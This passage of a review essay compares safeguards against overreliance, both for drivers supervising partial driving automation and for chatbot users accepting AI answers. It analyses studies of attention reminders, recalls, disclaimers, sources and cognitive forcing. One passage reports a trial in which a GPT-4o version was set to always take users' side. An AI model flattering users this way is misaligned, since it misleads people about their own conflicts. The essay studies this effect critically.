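Measures based on the finished text have a related weakness. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measuring AI's influence on writing by the similarity between texts. Similarity can show how much of a chatbot's wording a writer kept, but not whether the writer checked it. A writer who verified every sentence and changed none would score the same as one who pasted the text without reading it.

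Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a user gets 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and follows 40 of the wrong ones. A detector that flags 80% of those 40 cases and 20% of the other 960 would raise 32 correct alarms and 192 false ones. Six in seven alarms would be false, and people would soon learn to dismiss them all.

### How much a monitor has to record

Liu and colleagues logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, key presses, deletions, pauses of more than three seconds, switches to another tab, and the length of text participants copied or highlighted. They tracked participants both in the chat and on the task page.

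An ordinary chatbot cannot observe most of what users do to check or correct its answers, such as looking up a deadline on a court's website, ringing a friend or correcting the text after pasting it into an email. To find out, its maker would have to monitor the user's other tabs and programs. That would be a serious intrusion on privacy just to warn someone about a wrong date, particularly for people asking about an illness or a divorce. If the maker monitors only the chat window, users who check answers elsewhere will appear not to have checked them.

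Ford's cars suggest a partial compromise. According to the NTSB, the module that processes the driver's gaze saves only about six seconds of data, and only after a trigger such as a crash or sudden braking. But Ford also collects some gaze data wirelessly from a random selection of cars. Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, although owners can opt out later and keep the feature. Similarly, a user's own device could process signs that the user is checking a chatbot's answers, then delete them within minutes. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but some people would still dislike being watched while they read.

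### Satisfying the monitor without checking

A sign of attention is most informative when people have no other reason to give it. Once a nudge of the wheel silences a warning, people nudge the wheel for that purpose, and the nudge no longer shows that they are driving. AAA's researchers needed only a day or so to learn how to prevent each car's warnings. The San Antonio driver may not have been trying to fool the system, but his glances at the road had the same effect.

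Railways have used a version of this for much longer. British trains have a device that applies the brakes if the driver does not respond regularly. It helps when a driver falls asleep or suddenly becomes ill, but Carsten and colleagues conclude that such devices confirm that a driver is responsive, not that the driver is attending to the track. The researchers expect that frequent requests to confirm attention in a car would annoy drivers and could take their eyes off the road.

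The chatbot equivalent would be a button marked "I have checked this answer", or a rule that users must open a source before they can copy the text. Many users would click the button without checking, or open the source and close it unread. The maker would record more checking, although users might be catching no more errors than before. Requiring users to enter a fact from the source, such as its date, would make checking harder to fake, but a user could find the date without noticing that the source contradicts the answer.

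The important measure is whether users reject wrong answers, but a chatbot cannot observe this directly because it cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. If it could, it could correct them instead of monitoring the user. The chatbot's maker could plant errors in experiments to find out which clicks and pauses are associated with catching mistakes. If the maker then tied alerts or penalties to those behaviors, it would have to repeat the experiments, because users would have a reason to click and pause in the same ways without checking the answers.

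## Which safeguards changed drivers' behaviour

If drivers can satisfy a monitor without watching the road, a drop in warnings doesn't show that they are paying more attention. It is better to measure separately where drivers put their eyes and hands, how they respond to a hazard such as a stopped truck, and how often they crash.

In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers looking ahead with their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise didn't prevent these crashes either. The reminders would have seemed successful if the study had measured only drivers' eyes and hands, so crash avoidance needs to be measured separately.

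Most research on safeguards measures only where drivers look and whether their hands are on the wheel. Few studies test how drivers respond to hazards, and almost none can link a particular safeguard to crash rates.

### A month of Autopilot reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each driver had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only by measuring force on the steering wheel.

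To check that the driver was paying attention, the car first showed a silent message on the central screen, with a flashing blue light, for up to about 15 seconds. If the driver did not respond, it added one short tone, then two. If the driver still did not respond, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

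The drivers drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of the warnings at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
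| Warnings that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Per mile driven, first reminders that did not escalate rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The raw counts changed more, by 39% and 76%, but they do not adjust for how far each person drove. The estimated fall in escalated warnings is imprecise because it is based on only 72 events, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 83%.

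### Better compliance or better timing

One explanation is that drivers began answering the first reminder promptly, so the car seldom had to escalate. Another is that they learned how long they could ignore the wheel before anything unpleasant happened, and used that time for other things.

Drivers took their hands off the wheel more over time and received more first reminders, so compliance describes only part of how their behaviour changed. In the periods around first reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Glances away from the road and the screen rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on phones, food, conversation and other things unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended.

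The 26% rise in reminders understates how much more often drivers took both hands off the wheel, because the sensor often missed a hand that was resting on it. If the shares in the table apply to first reminders, those given when both hands were off more than tripled, from about 52 per 1,000 miles in week 1 to about 189 in week 4. Those given when a hand was already on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. Drivers seem to have been learning both what movement the sensor would detect and that letting go had little consequence.

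Mueller and colleagues are only partly right that drivers learned to respond more quickly. First reminders got about 0.4 seconds shorter, but the time drivers took to put a hand back on the wheel did not change significantly. Some drivers never used their hands, and in 126 cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

The evidence therefore suggests that drivers learned the timing of the warnings, though they did comply with each one in the narrow sense of making it stop. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey warned against systems that train drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

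The study cannot show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip, because analysts coded video only from ten seconds before each warning until ten seconds after it. At week 4's warning rate and a speed of 60 mph, those periods cover roughly an eighth of the driving. The drivers were also getting used to both a new car and a new system, and the study had no comparison group without reminders.

The new pattern was also not clearly more dangerous. Suppose a driver can avoid a hazard by looking up within five seconds of its appearance. A driver who looks away for 30 seconds will look up too late for any hazard that appears in the first 25, but one who looks away for four seconds will always look up in time. Ten four-second lapses could therefore be safer than one 30-second lapse, even though they total 40 seconds. But this is true only if the driver takes in the road between lapses, and the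 Ford driver in San Antonio failed to do so in glances of 0.4 seconds.

### What a reminder does in the moment

Autopilot's first reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They spent 77% of their time looking at the road, mirrors and windows before it appeared, 56% while it was on and 74% afterwards. The share spent looking at the central screen rose from 12% before the reminder to 32% while it was on.

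Reminders had more effect on hands-off driving than on non-driving activities. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a first reminder and 35% in the ten seconds after it, while non-driving activities fell only from 26% to 23%. A driver could comply with the reminder and still carry on eating or talking on the phone.

This result depends on the design, because drivers have to look at a central screen to read a message but can notice a sound or a vibrating seat without looking away from the road. Escalated warnings used sound, but analysts could not code glances in 42 of the 72 recordings, mostly because of darkness or sunglasses. That left too few to show whether these warnings brought drivers' eyes back to the road.

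Better reminders don't necessarily stop drivers from getting distracted. According to IIHS, the third group in the Volvo study drove after two software updates, one to lane centering and one to attention reminders, and was still distracted for more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist. But this group differed from the others in more than its software, so the figure doesn't show that the new reminders were worse.

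### Lockouts

Escalation gives drivers a reason to respond to the early warnings, and a lockout is its most severe step. In the Autopilot study, four of the 14 drivers had 16 lockouts between them, and one had 12 of those. The weekly number of lockouts fell from nine to four, then two, then one.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter people who are prone to long spells of inattention. This is plausible, since regular users of partial automation find a lockout far more unpleasant than a reminder. But the evidence comes largely from one driver, who was locked out 12 times and responded sooner as the weeks passed.

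Drivers also seem to have changed their behavior mainly before escalation began. In week 1, 9 of the 38 escalated warnings (24%) ended in a lockout, and the share was nearly the same in week 2 (24%) and week 3 (25%). Lockouts became rarer because fewer warnings escalated. Fear of another lockout could explain the drop, but so could practice with the reminders, and drivers who had never had a lockout were learning the same sequence.

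Some drivers may have been locked out because they misunderstood the warnings. Analysts could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 cases, and in eight of those nine at least one hand was on the wheel when the warnings began. A driver in that position might think the warning is an error, not realising that the sensor needs a turning force. In three cases, the car skipped the middle warnings and went straight from the silent message to the lockout stage.

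Three of the four drivers also tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them tried at least once within two seconds of losing it. Either they had not understood the message or they wanted to carry on regardless. In both cases, the lockout kept Autopilot off until the next trip, which slowing the car could not have done. It is unknown whether these drivers spent the extra time in manual control watching the road or picked the phone up again without any automation to keep them in their lane.

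### Cameras and hands-free driving

AAA's road tests showed that camera systems can warn a distracted driver much sooner than steering sensors can. Researchers have seldom compared the same driving system with and without a camera, so it is less clear whether cameras help drivers supervise better over months.

There is partial evidence from GM's Super Cruise, which monitors the driver's face and allows hands-free driving. Fourteen people in the Boston area each drove a Cadillac with the system for a month, covering 5,514 miles with it on. Researchers identified 265 occasions when Super Cruise asked the driver to take over, and analysed 187 of them in detail. In the ten seconds before these requests, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time but were still looking at the road about 80% of the time.

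Most drivers also reacted quickly, putting a hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds of the request. Those who had been driving hands-free took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand on the wheel. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds.

However, the request drew drivers' eyes away from the road. The share of glances at the road fell from 80% to 69%, while glances at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%. Drivers took about six seconds to start returning to their earlier pattern. They may, understandably, have been trying to work out what the car had just stopped doing, but at a moment when they needed to watch the road.

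This evidence covers how drivers respond to a request from the car, not to a hazard the car has failed to detect. In the last seconds before the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the cars issued no prompts. The Super Cruise study also had no comparison group driving without a camera, so it can't show that the camera kept drivers attentive.

The study Cicchino cites found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk with Super Cruise, but it tested steering, hands-free driving and monitoring together. The monitoring camera might be preventing crashes that the hands-free steering would otherwise cause, and the overall crash risk would look the same.

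### Steering that accepts the driver's input

Other safeguards act before the driver becomes inattentive. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping to steer when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, whereas Tesla's switches its steering off and GM's pauses it. Drivers who can make these adjustments without losing the automation have less reason to leave all the steering to it.

In the survey of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and GM owners, few understood what a nudge of the wheel would do. When asked how they would handle situations that make most drivers uneasy, Ford and Nissan owners were more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer themselves. This was true regardless of how they thought their own system worked, so experience with the steering may have shaped their habits even where they could not describe it.

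But these are stated intentions, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in ways unrelated to the steering. A better test would give the same drivers the same car with each kind of steering and record whether they move away from a truck crowding the lane.

A system that resumes steering after a nudge should avoid the override crashes that NHTSA found with Autopilot. No one has measured how many crashes this would prevent in practice or whether it would introduce others.

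### Limits on where the system works

A map-based limit lets a system switch on only on certain highways, so unlike a reminder, it does not depend on the driver's cooperation. In both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, a truck was crossing the highway in front of a Tesla on Autopilot. Limiting Autopilot to highways without such crossings would have kept it off in both places.

The drivers might still have died if they had been steering for themselves, because the trucks would still have been in the way and the drivers might have been distracted. But a driver who has to steer must look up every few seconds to stay in the lane, and in Williston an attentive driver had time to see the truck.

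Limiting where a system works does little to make drivers supervise it on the roads where it is allowed. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened in hands-free mode on highways that Ford had approved for it. The approved road in the Philadelphia crash included a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Restricting the feature to approved roads could also encourage drivers to think that the car can handle everything on them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

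### Training

Training could in principle correct the false beliefs that lead drivers to stop supervising. The AAA Foundation's experiment with Super Cruise gave some support to this, but its more cautious materials taught the car's limits and the driver's responsibility together.

A trial in 2024 separated them. Training that concentrated on the driver's responsibility helped, while training on the system's limitations did not.

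One possible reason is that a list of limitations is hard to use on the road. A driver has to remember the right item at the right moment from a list that may include stationary vehicles, sharp bends, faded lane markings, low sun and roadworks. Drivers may even conclude that they can relax when none of these is present. "You are driving, so watch the road" is easier to remember and covers failures that nobody has listed. This explanation is a guess, and drivers still have to act on the lesson after the car has handled everything for a month.

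The 14 Autopilot drivers had 90 minutes of instruction, much more than most buyers get, and still took their hands off the wheel more as the weeks passed. They might have done so sooner without the instruction. The test-track crashes are a stronger warning, because people drove into something they could see despite explicit instructions about the driver's responsibility. Training might change where drivers look but not what they expect the car to do.

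### Tesla's recall as a field test

The Autopilot recall of December 2023 (number 23V838) put several of these safeguards into about two million cars. NHTSA had found that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla responded with a software update that made five changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Mode confusion | An optional setting that switches Autopilot on with a single pull. With it on, an accidental steering override cancels the cruise control as well as the steering. |
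| Use away from highways | Stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls such as signals |
| Drivers disengaging as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments of use |
| Drivers disengaging later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

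The update reached most cars quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had dealt with 90% of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by its report for the first quarter of 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. These figures don't measure whether drivers changed their behaviour.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives crashes in updated cars and the results of the agency's preliminary tests as the two main reasons. NHTSA had identified 20 such crashes. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of grip on a slippery road, and five followed an accidental steering override.

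In the tests, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began between cars before the update and updated cars whose cabin camera was covered. The result suggests that this part of the update did little for cars without a usable camera or for drivers willing to cover the lens. Warnings may still have come earlier when the camera had a clear view.

NHTSA was also concerned about how easily drivers could undo the remedy. On cars that received the update after sale, the setting meant to prevent mode confusion was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu, and the agency's testers could change it while driving. Owners who do not know that a nudge cancels the automated steering are unlikely to look for a setting that makes the cancellation more obvious. Investigators therefore cannot learn much from the five override crashes about whether the setting works unless they know which of those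 cars had it on.

The second change also stopped short of a limit on where Autopilot works. Drivers could still use it away from highways, under stricter monitoring.

### Why 20 crashes cannot measure the effect

The 20 crashes include all three types, so the update did not eliminate any of them. We can't tell whether it made them rarer without knowing how far the updated cars drove with Autopilot on.

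A count of 20 crashes of these types in updated cars doesn't show whether the update helped or harmed unless we also know how many miles those cars drove on Autopilot. For example, the rate before the recall might have been one such crash per 20 million Autopilot miles. If updated cars then drove 200 million Autopilot miles, the old rate would give 10 crashes, so 20 would mean the rate had doubled. If they drove a billion, the old rate would give 50, so 20 would mean the rate had fallen by 60%.

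Comparing crashes per month before and after the update is no more reliable. NHTSA's original investigation included 467 crashes over about 68 months, or nearly seven a month. The 20 later crashes came in about four and a half months, or about four a month. But the number of Teslas on the road had changed, the update did not reach every car on the first day, and carmakers often learn of crashes late. The later count was also preliminary.

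Mileage figures alone would not settle the matter, because the crash counts are small enough for chance to affect them heavily. If crashes occur independently, a count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31 over the same distance, and the five override crashes are compatible with an average of roughly two to 12. With counts this small, we could detect only a very large change in risk.

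NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information in May 2024. It requested weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and monthly mileage back to January 2021. It also asked how many warnings and suspensions there had been, and how many cars had the optional setting switched on. With those figures, investigators could at least see whether warnings and suspensions changed after the update, long before there were enough crashes to compare.

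A fall in crashes after the recall could come from any of several changes. Tesla released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes, both of which NHTSA had raised before the recall. It also altered the sensitivity of the new monitoring that follows activation.

A staged release would have been more informative. Tesla sends updates over the air, so it could have given a random half of the cars the new safeguards a few months early. Random assignment would have removed most differences in drivers, roads and weather from the comparison between the two halves. The ethical objection to delaying a safety fix is weaker when nobody knows whether the fix works, and an update takes some weeks to reach two million cars anyway.

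The inquiry appears to be unfinished. RecallCheck's copy of the agency's list, *NHTSA Investigations*, showed RQ24009 as open in about spring 2026, and NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. More than two and a half years after the inquiry began, there is no public estimate of how the recall affected crashes.

### Ratings of safeguards

In March 2024, IIHS published ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial driving automation systems. None earned the top rating of good. Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal, and the other eleven, including Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, were rated poor. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the recall.

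To score well in the IIHS ratings, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and slow the car and lock out the driver if they do not respond. It must also accept some steering from the driver and refuse to work if the driver is not wearing a seat belt. IIHS intends the ratings to push carmakers towards safer designs, and the direction is sensible on most of these points.

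The ratings assess how systems are designed and do not show that drivers of the Lexus watch the road more or crash less than drivers of a Ford. Some of the requirements, such as lockouts, are based on very small studies. A carmaker could meet every requirement and still sell a system whose owners learn to pass its attention checks with well-timed glances at the road.

### How strong the evidence is

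In this table, "moderate" means that on-road studies or tests agree but don't rule out other explanations. "Weak" means that the evidence comes from a very small study, relies on stated intentions or is indirect.

| Safeguard | Eyes and hands | Response to a hazard | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention reminders | Moderate: drivers stop the alert within seconds, but also learn its timing | Weak, and discouraging: some drivers still hit what they were looking at | No usable evidence |
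| Escalating alerts | Moderate: fewer warnings escalated over a month, without a comparison group | None | None |
| Lockouts | Weak: 16 events, 12 from one driver | None | None |
| Camera monitoring | Moderate for earlier alerts, weak for lasting attention | Weak: drivers respond quickly to a request to take over | Weak: no clear difference for Super Cruise as a whole |
| Steering that accepts driver input | Weak: owners say they would steer more | None | Weak: should avoid one known type of crash |
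| Limits on where the system works | None on permitted roads | None | Weak: would have kept Autopilot off in some fatal crashes |
| Training on responsibility | Weak: helped in one trial | Weak, and discouraging: instructions did not prevent test-track crashes | None |
| Training on limitations | Weak: no benefit in the same trial | Weak, and discouraging, as above | None |
| Recall 23V838 as a package | No public measurement | No public measurement | 20 early crashes, with no mileage to compare them with |

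## Which safeguards changed chatbot users' behaviour

Researchers can test safeguards for chatbot users more directly than safeguards for drivers, because planting a mistake in a chatbot's answer to a puzzle hurts nobody.

A good safeguard makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice more often. People also have to tolerate it, since they can easily switch to another chatbot. Few experiments measure all three outcomes.

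### Thinking before seeing the answer

**Cognitive forcing** is an interface step that makes users think for themselves before they see or accept an AI's answer. It comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice before modern chatbots existed. The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four.

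Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds for it or make their own choice first. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles. The rate at which they followed the AI on the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance.

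The obstacles undid less than half of the harm. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 27% for those who faced an obstacle.

The obstacles made almost no difference to accuracy across all the questions (57% against 56%). If people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts their accuracy when the AI was right at 67% with an obstacle and 72% without, so people seem to have rejected a little more good advice.

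The experiment offers mixed evidence for the finding it is known for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. People found the obstacles more complex, but average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly. The stronger result is a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and her colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who do not. Both groups got better at spotting the ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, only the first group clearly improved at getting the whole decision right, from 2% to 11%. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the users who are least inclined to check.

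### Three remedies for language models

In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three safeguards in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

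A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported.

| LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
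|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left for the user to work out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, as did leaving the answer unstated. Both also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although those increases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. None of the three significantly changed how many questions people got right in the end.

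Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose the advice is right in nine out of ten cases where it differs from the user's first answer. At the rates in the table, users given ordinary advice would wrongly follow or reject it in 36 out of 100 such cases. Highlighting would raise this to 47, and the disclaimer would lower it to about 31. Highlighting would prevent two cases of over-reliance but add 13 of under-reliance.

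Results for the jars were less encouraging, as no remedy significantly improved the balance between following helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice. Leaving people to do the last step of the calculation made many of them ignore the advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, they rejected 33% of helpful advice instead of 9%, and followed 57% of unhelpful advice instead of 85%.

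People rated all three remedies as less helpful than ordinary advice. Highlighting did worst because it also lowered people's confidence and made them think the advice was less accurate. Highlighting is also hard to interpret, since a model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, even when the fact is not in doubt.

Doubt is easier to understand when it is expressed in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to over-rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. The earlier experiment with hedges suggests that such phrases are of little use unless they appear mainly with wrong answers.

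### Warnings that stay on the screen

Participants in Bo and her colleagues' study saw the disclaimer at most four times, as part of the advice. A standing disclaimer, such as a line under the chat box, appears with every question. Because it is the same for every answer, it can't help users decide which ones to check. Bo and her colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time, as drivers learned to silence reminders without changing much else.

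In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a warning worded almost the same as ChatGPT's own. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the student saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it.

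The study is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The researchers made the cases ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The students also took so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have reduced their use of it much. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis with a warning runs from 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without one, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

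The largest trial tested warnings about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. One group saw no banner above the chat. The second group's banner said that the chatbot was AI, and the third group's added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner also said that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

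The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, and made them less keen to use it again. But people remained about as sure they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. For example, the strongest label might have reduced people's certainty by up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

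A warning can therefore change what people think of a chatbot without much changing how they use its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people felt just as understood by the chatbot with the labels, and that they may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on themselves.

Stronger warnings might just make people suspicious of everything. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified shapes with an unreliable AI. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

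### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Disclaimers became less common in models' answers while researchers were testing them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional and that its answer was no substitute for professional advice.

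Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in the comparison, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but almost never in answers about medicines. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. One exception was in medical imaging, where Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays.

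The count excludes advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface, so they would not have seen any warning that an app displays.

The trials suggest that people ignore disclaimers, so the decline in disclaimers is probably not the serious threat to patients that Sharma and colleagues consider it to be. The decline may matter more as a sign of what companies want. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust and increase use.

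A disclaimer could still be informative if it appeared mainly on risky answers. The models that Sharma and colleagues tested included disclaimers more often for worrying images than for normal ones. But for text, disclaimers were least common on questions about medicines and emergencies, where a mistake could do the most harm.

### Explanations and sources

In principle, an explanation lets users check the reasoning, and a source lets them compare the answer with something the chatbot did not write. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested both with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

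| What came with the answer | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Rating of the justification for right answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% | 2.6 |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 68% | 27% | 4.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% | 6.0 |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People liked having them, and they added only about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right. Over-reliance was probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own.

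Sources alone led to the least over-reliance. But at the rates in the table, people would answer more questions correctly with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone if the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, they would get about 77 questions in 100 right with both and 71 with sources alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, though.

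The mere presence of links also reassured some participants, who wrote that an answer with sources felt more credible. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions unaided and then with a language model, and judged whether each source it cited supported its answer. When the doctors were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, those figures were 65% and 8%.

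The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, which would make the figures exaggerate the effect of the citation itself. Still, the figures show that sources help only if readers can tell whether they support the claim, and even trained readers often can't.

People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, they followed 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions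 may explain part of the gap. Software that highlights contradictions might help, and unlike a standing disclaimer, it would alert users to a problem in a particular answer.

### Prompts and delays

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts that ask users to question an answer before they accept it. The study had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, and three of the five drafts contained errors. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's assumptions, and another asked what would happen if an important step changed. Some people got both prompts, and others got none.

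People asked about assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people asked the "what if" question. But they did not do significantly better than people with no prompt, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to add one. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found lower odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt than with none, which conflicts with the raw averages. The benefit is too uncertain to justify interrupting everyone.

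People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the pair was not the most effective version and did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

A delay gives users time to form their own view, but it helps only if they use that time. In Buçinca and her colleagues' experiment, the 30-second wait did not differ significantly from the other two obstacles, and it would be tedious on every answer. Suppose a user gets 1,000 answers from a chatbot, 50 of them wrong, and normally follows 40 of the wrong ones. If the delay prevented a quarter of those mistakes, roughly the effect on the choice of ingredient, it would prevent 10 mistakes and add more than eight hours of waiting, or 50 minutes for each mistake prevented.

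Delaying only the answers to risky questions would take less of users' time. Suppose 30 of the 40 mistakes came from 200 risky questions, such as those about drug doses or legal deadlines. A delay on those alone would prevent seven or eight mistakes, with about 13 minutes of waiting for each one prevented. The chatbot would only have to recognise a risky topic, which is much easier than recognising that its own answer is wrong. These numbers are invented, though, and people may learn to look at something else for 30 seconds.

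### Payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. With payment and feedback, they still followed more than half. Payment gives people a reason to check answers, and feedback helps them judge how often to check. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the improvement.

In the film-trivia experiments, payment alone raised the share of "I don't know" answers only from 3% to 8%, still far below the rate among people without AI, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

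Real users often have more at stake than ten cents, so a lack of motivation may not be their main problem. Feedback is harder to give outside a laboratory. A chatbot could ask a month later whether a user's landlord returned the deposit, but many users would not reply, and a good outcome doesn't prove that the advice was right.

### Teaching people about AI

Teaching high school seniors about ChatGPT did not significantly reduce their over-reliance on it in one study. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text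 made students reject more correct suggestions.

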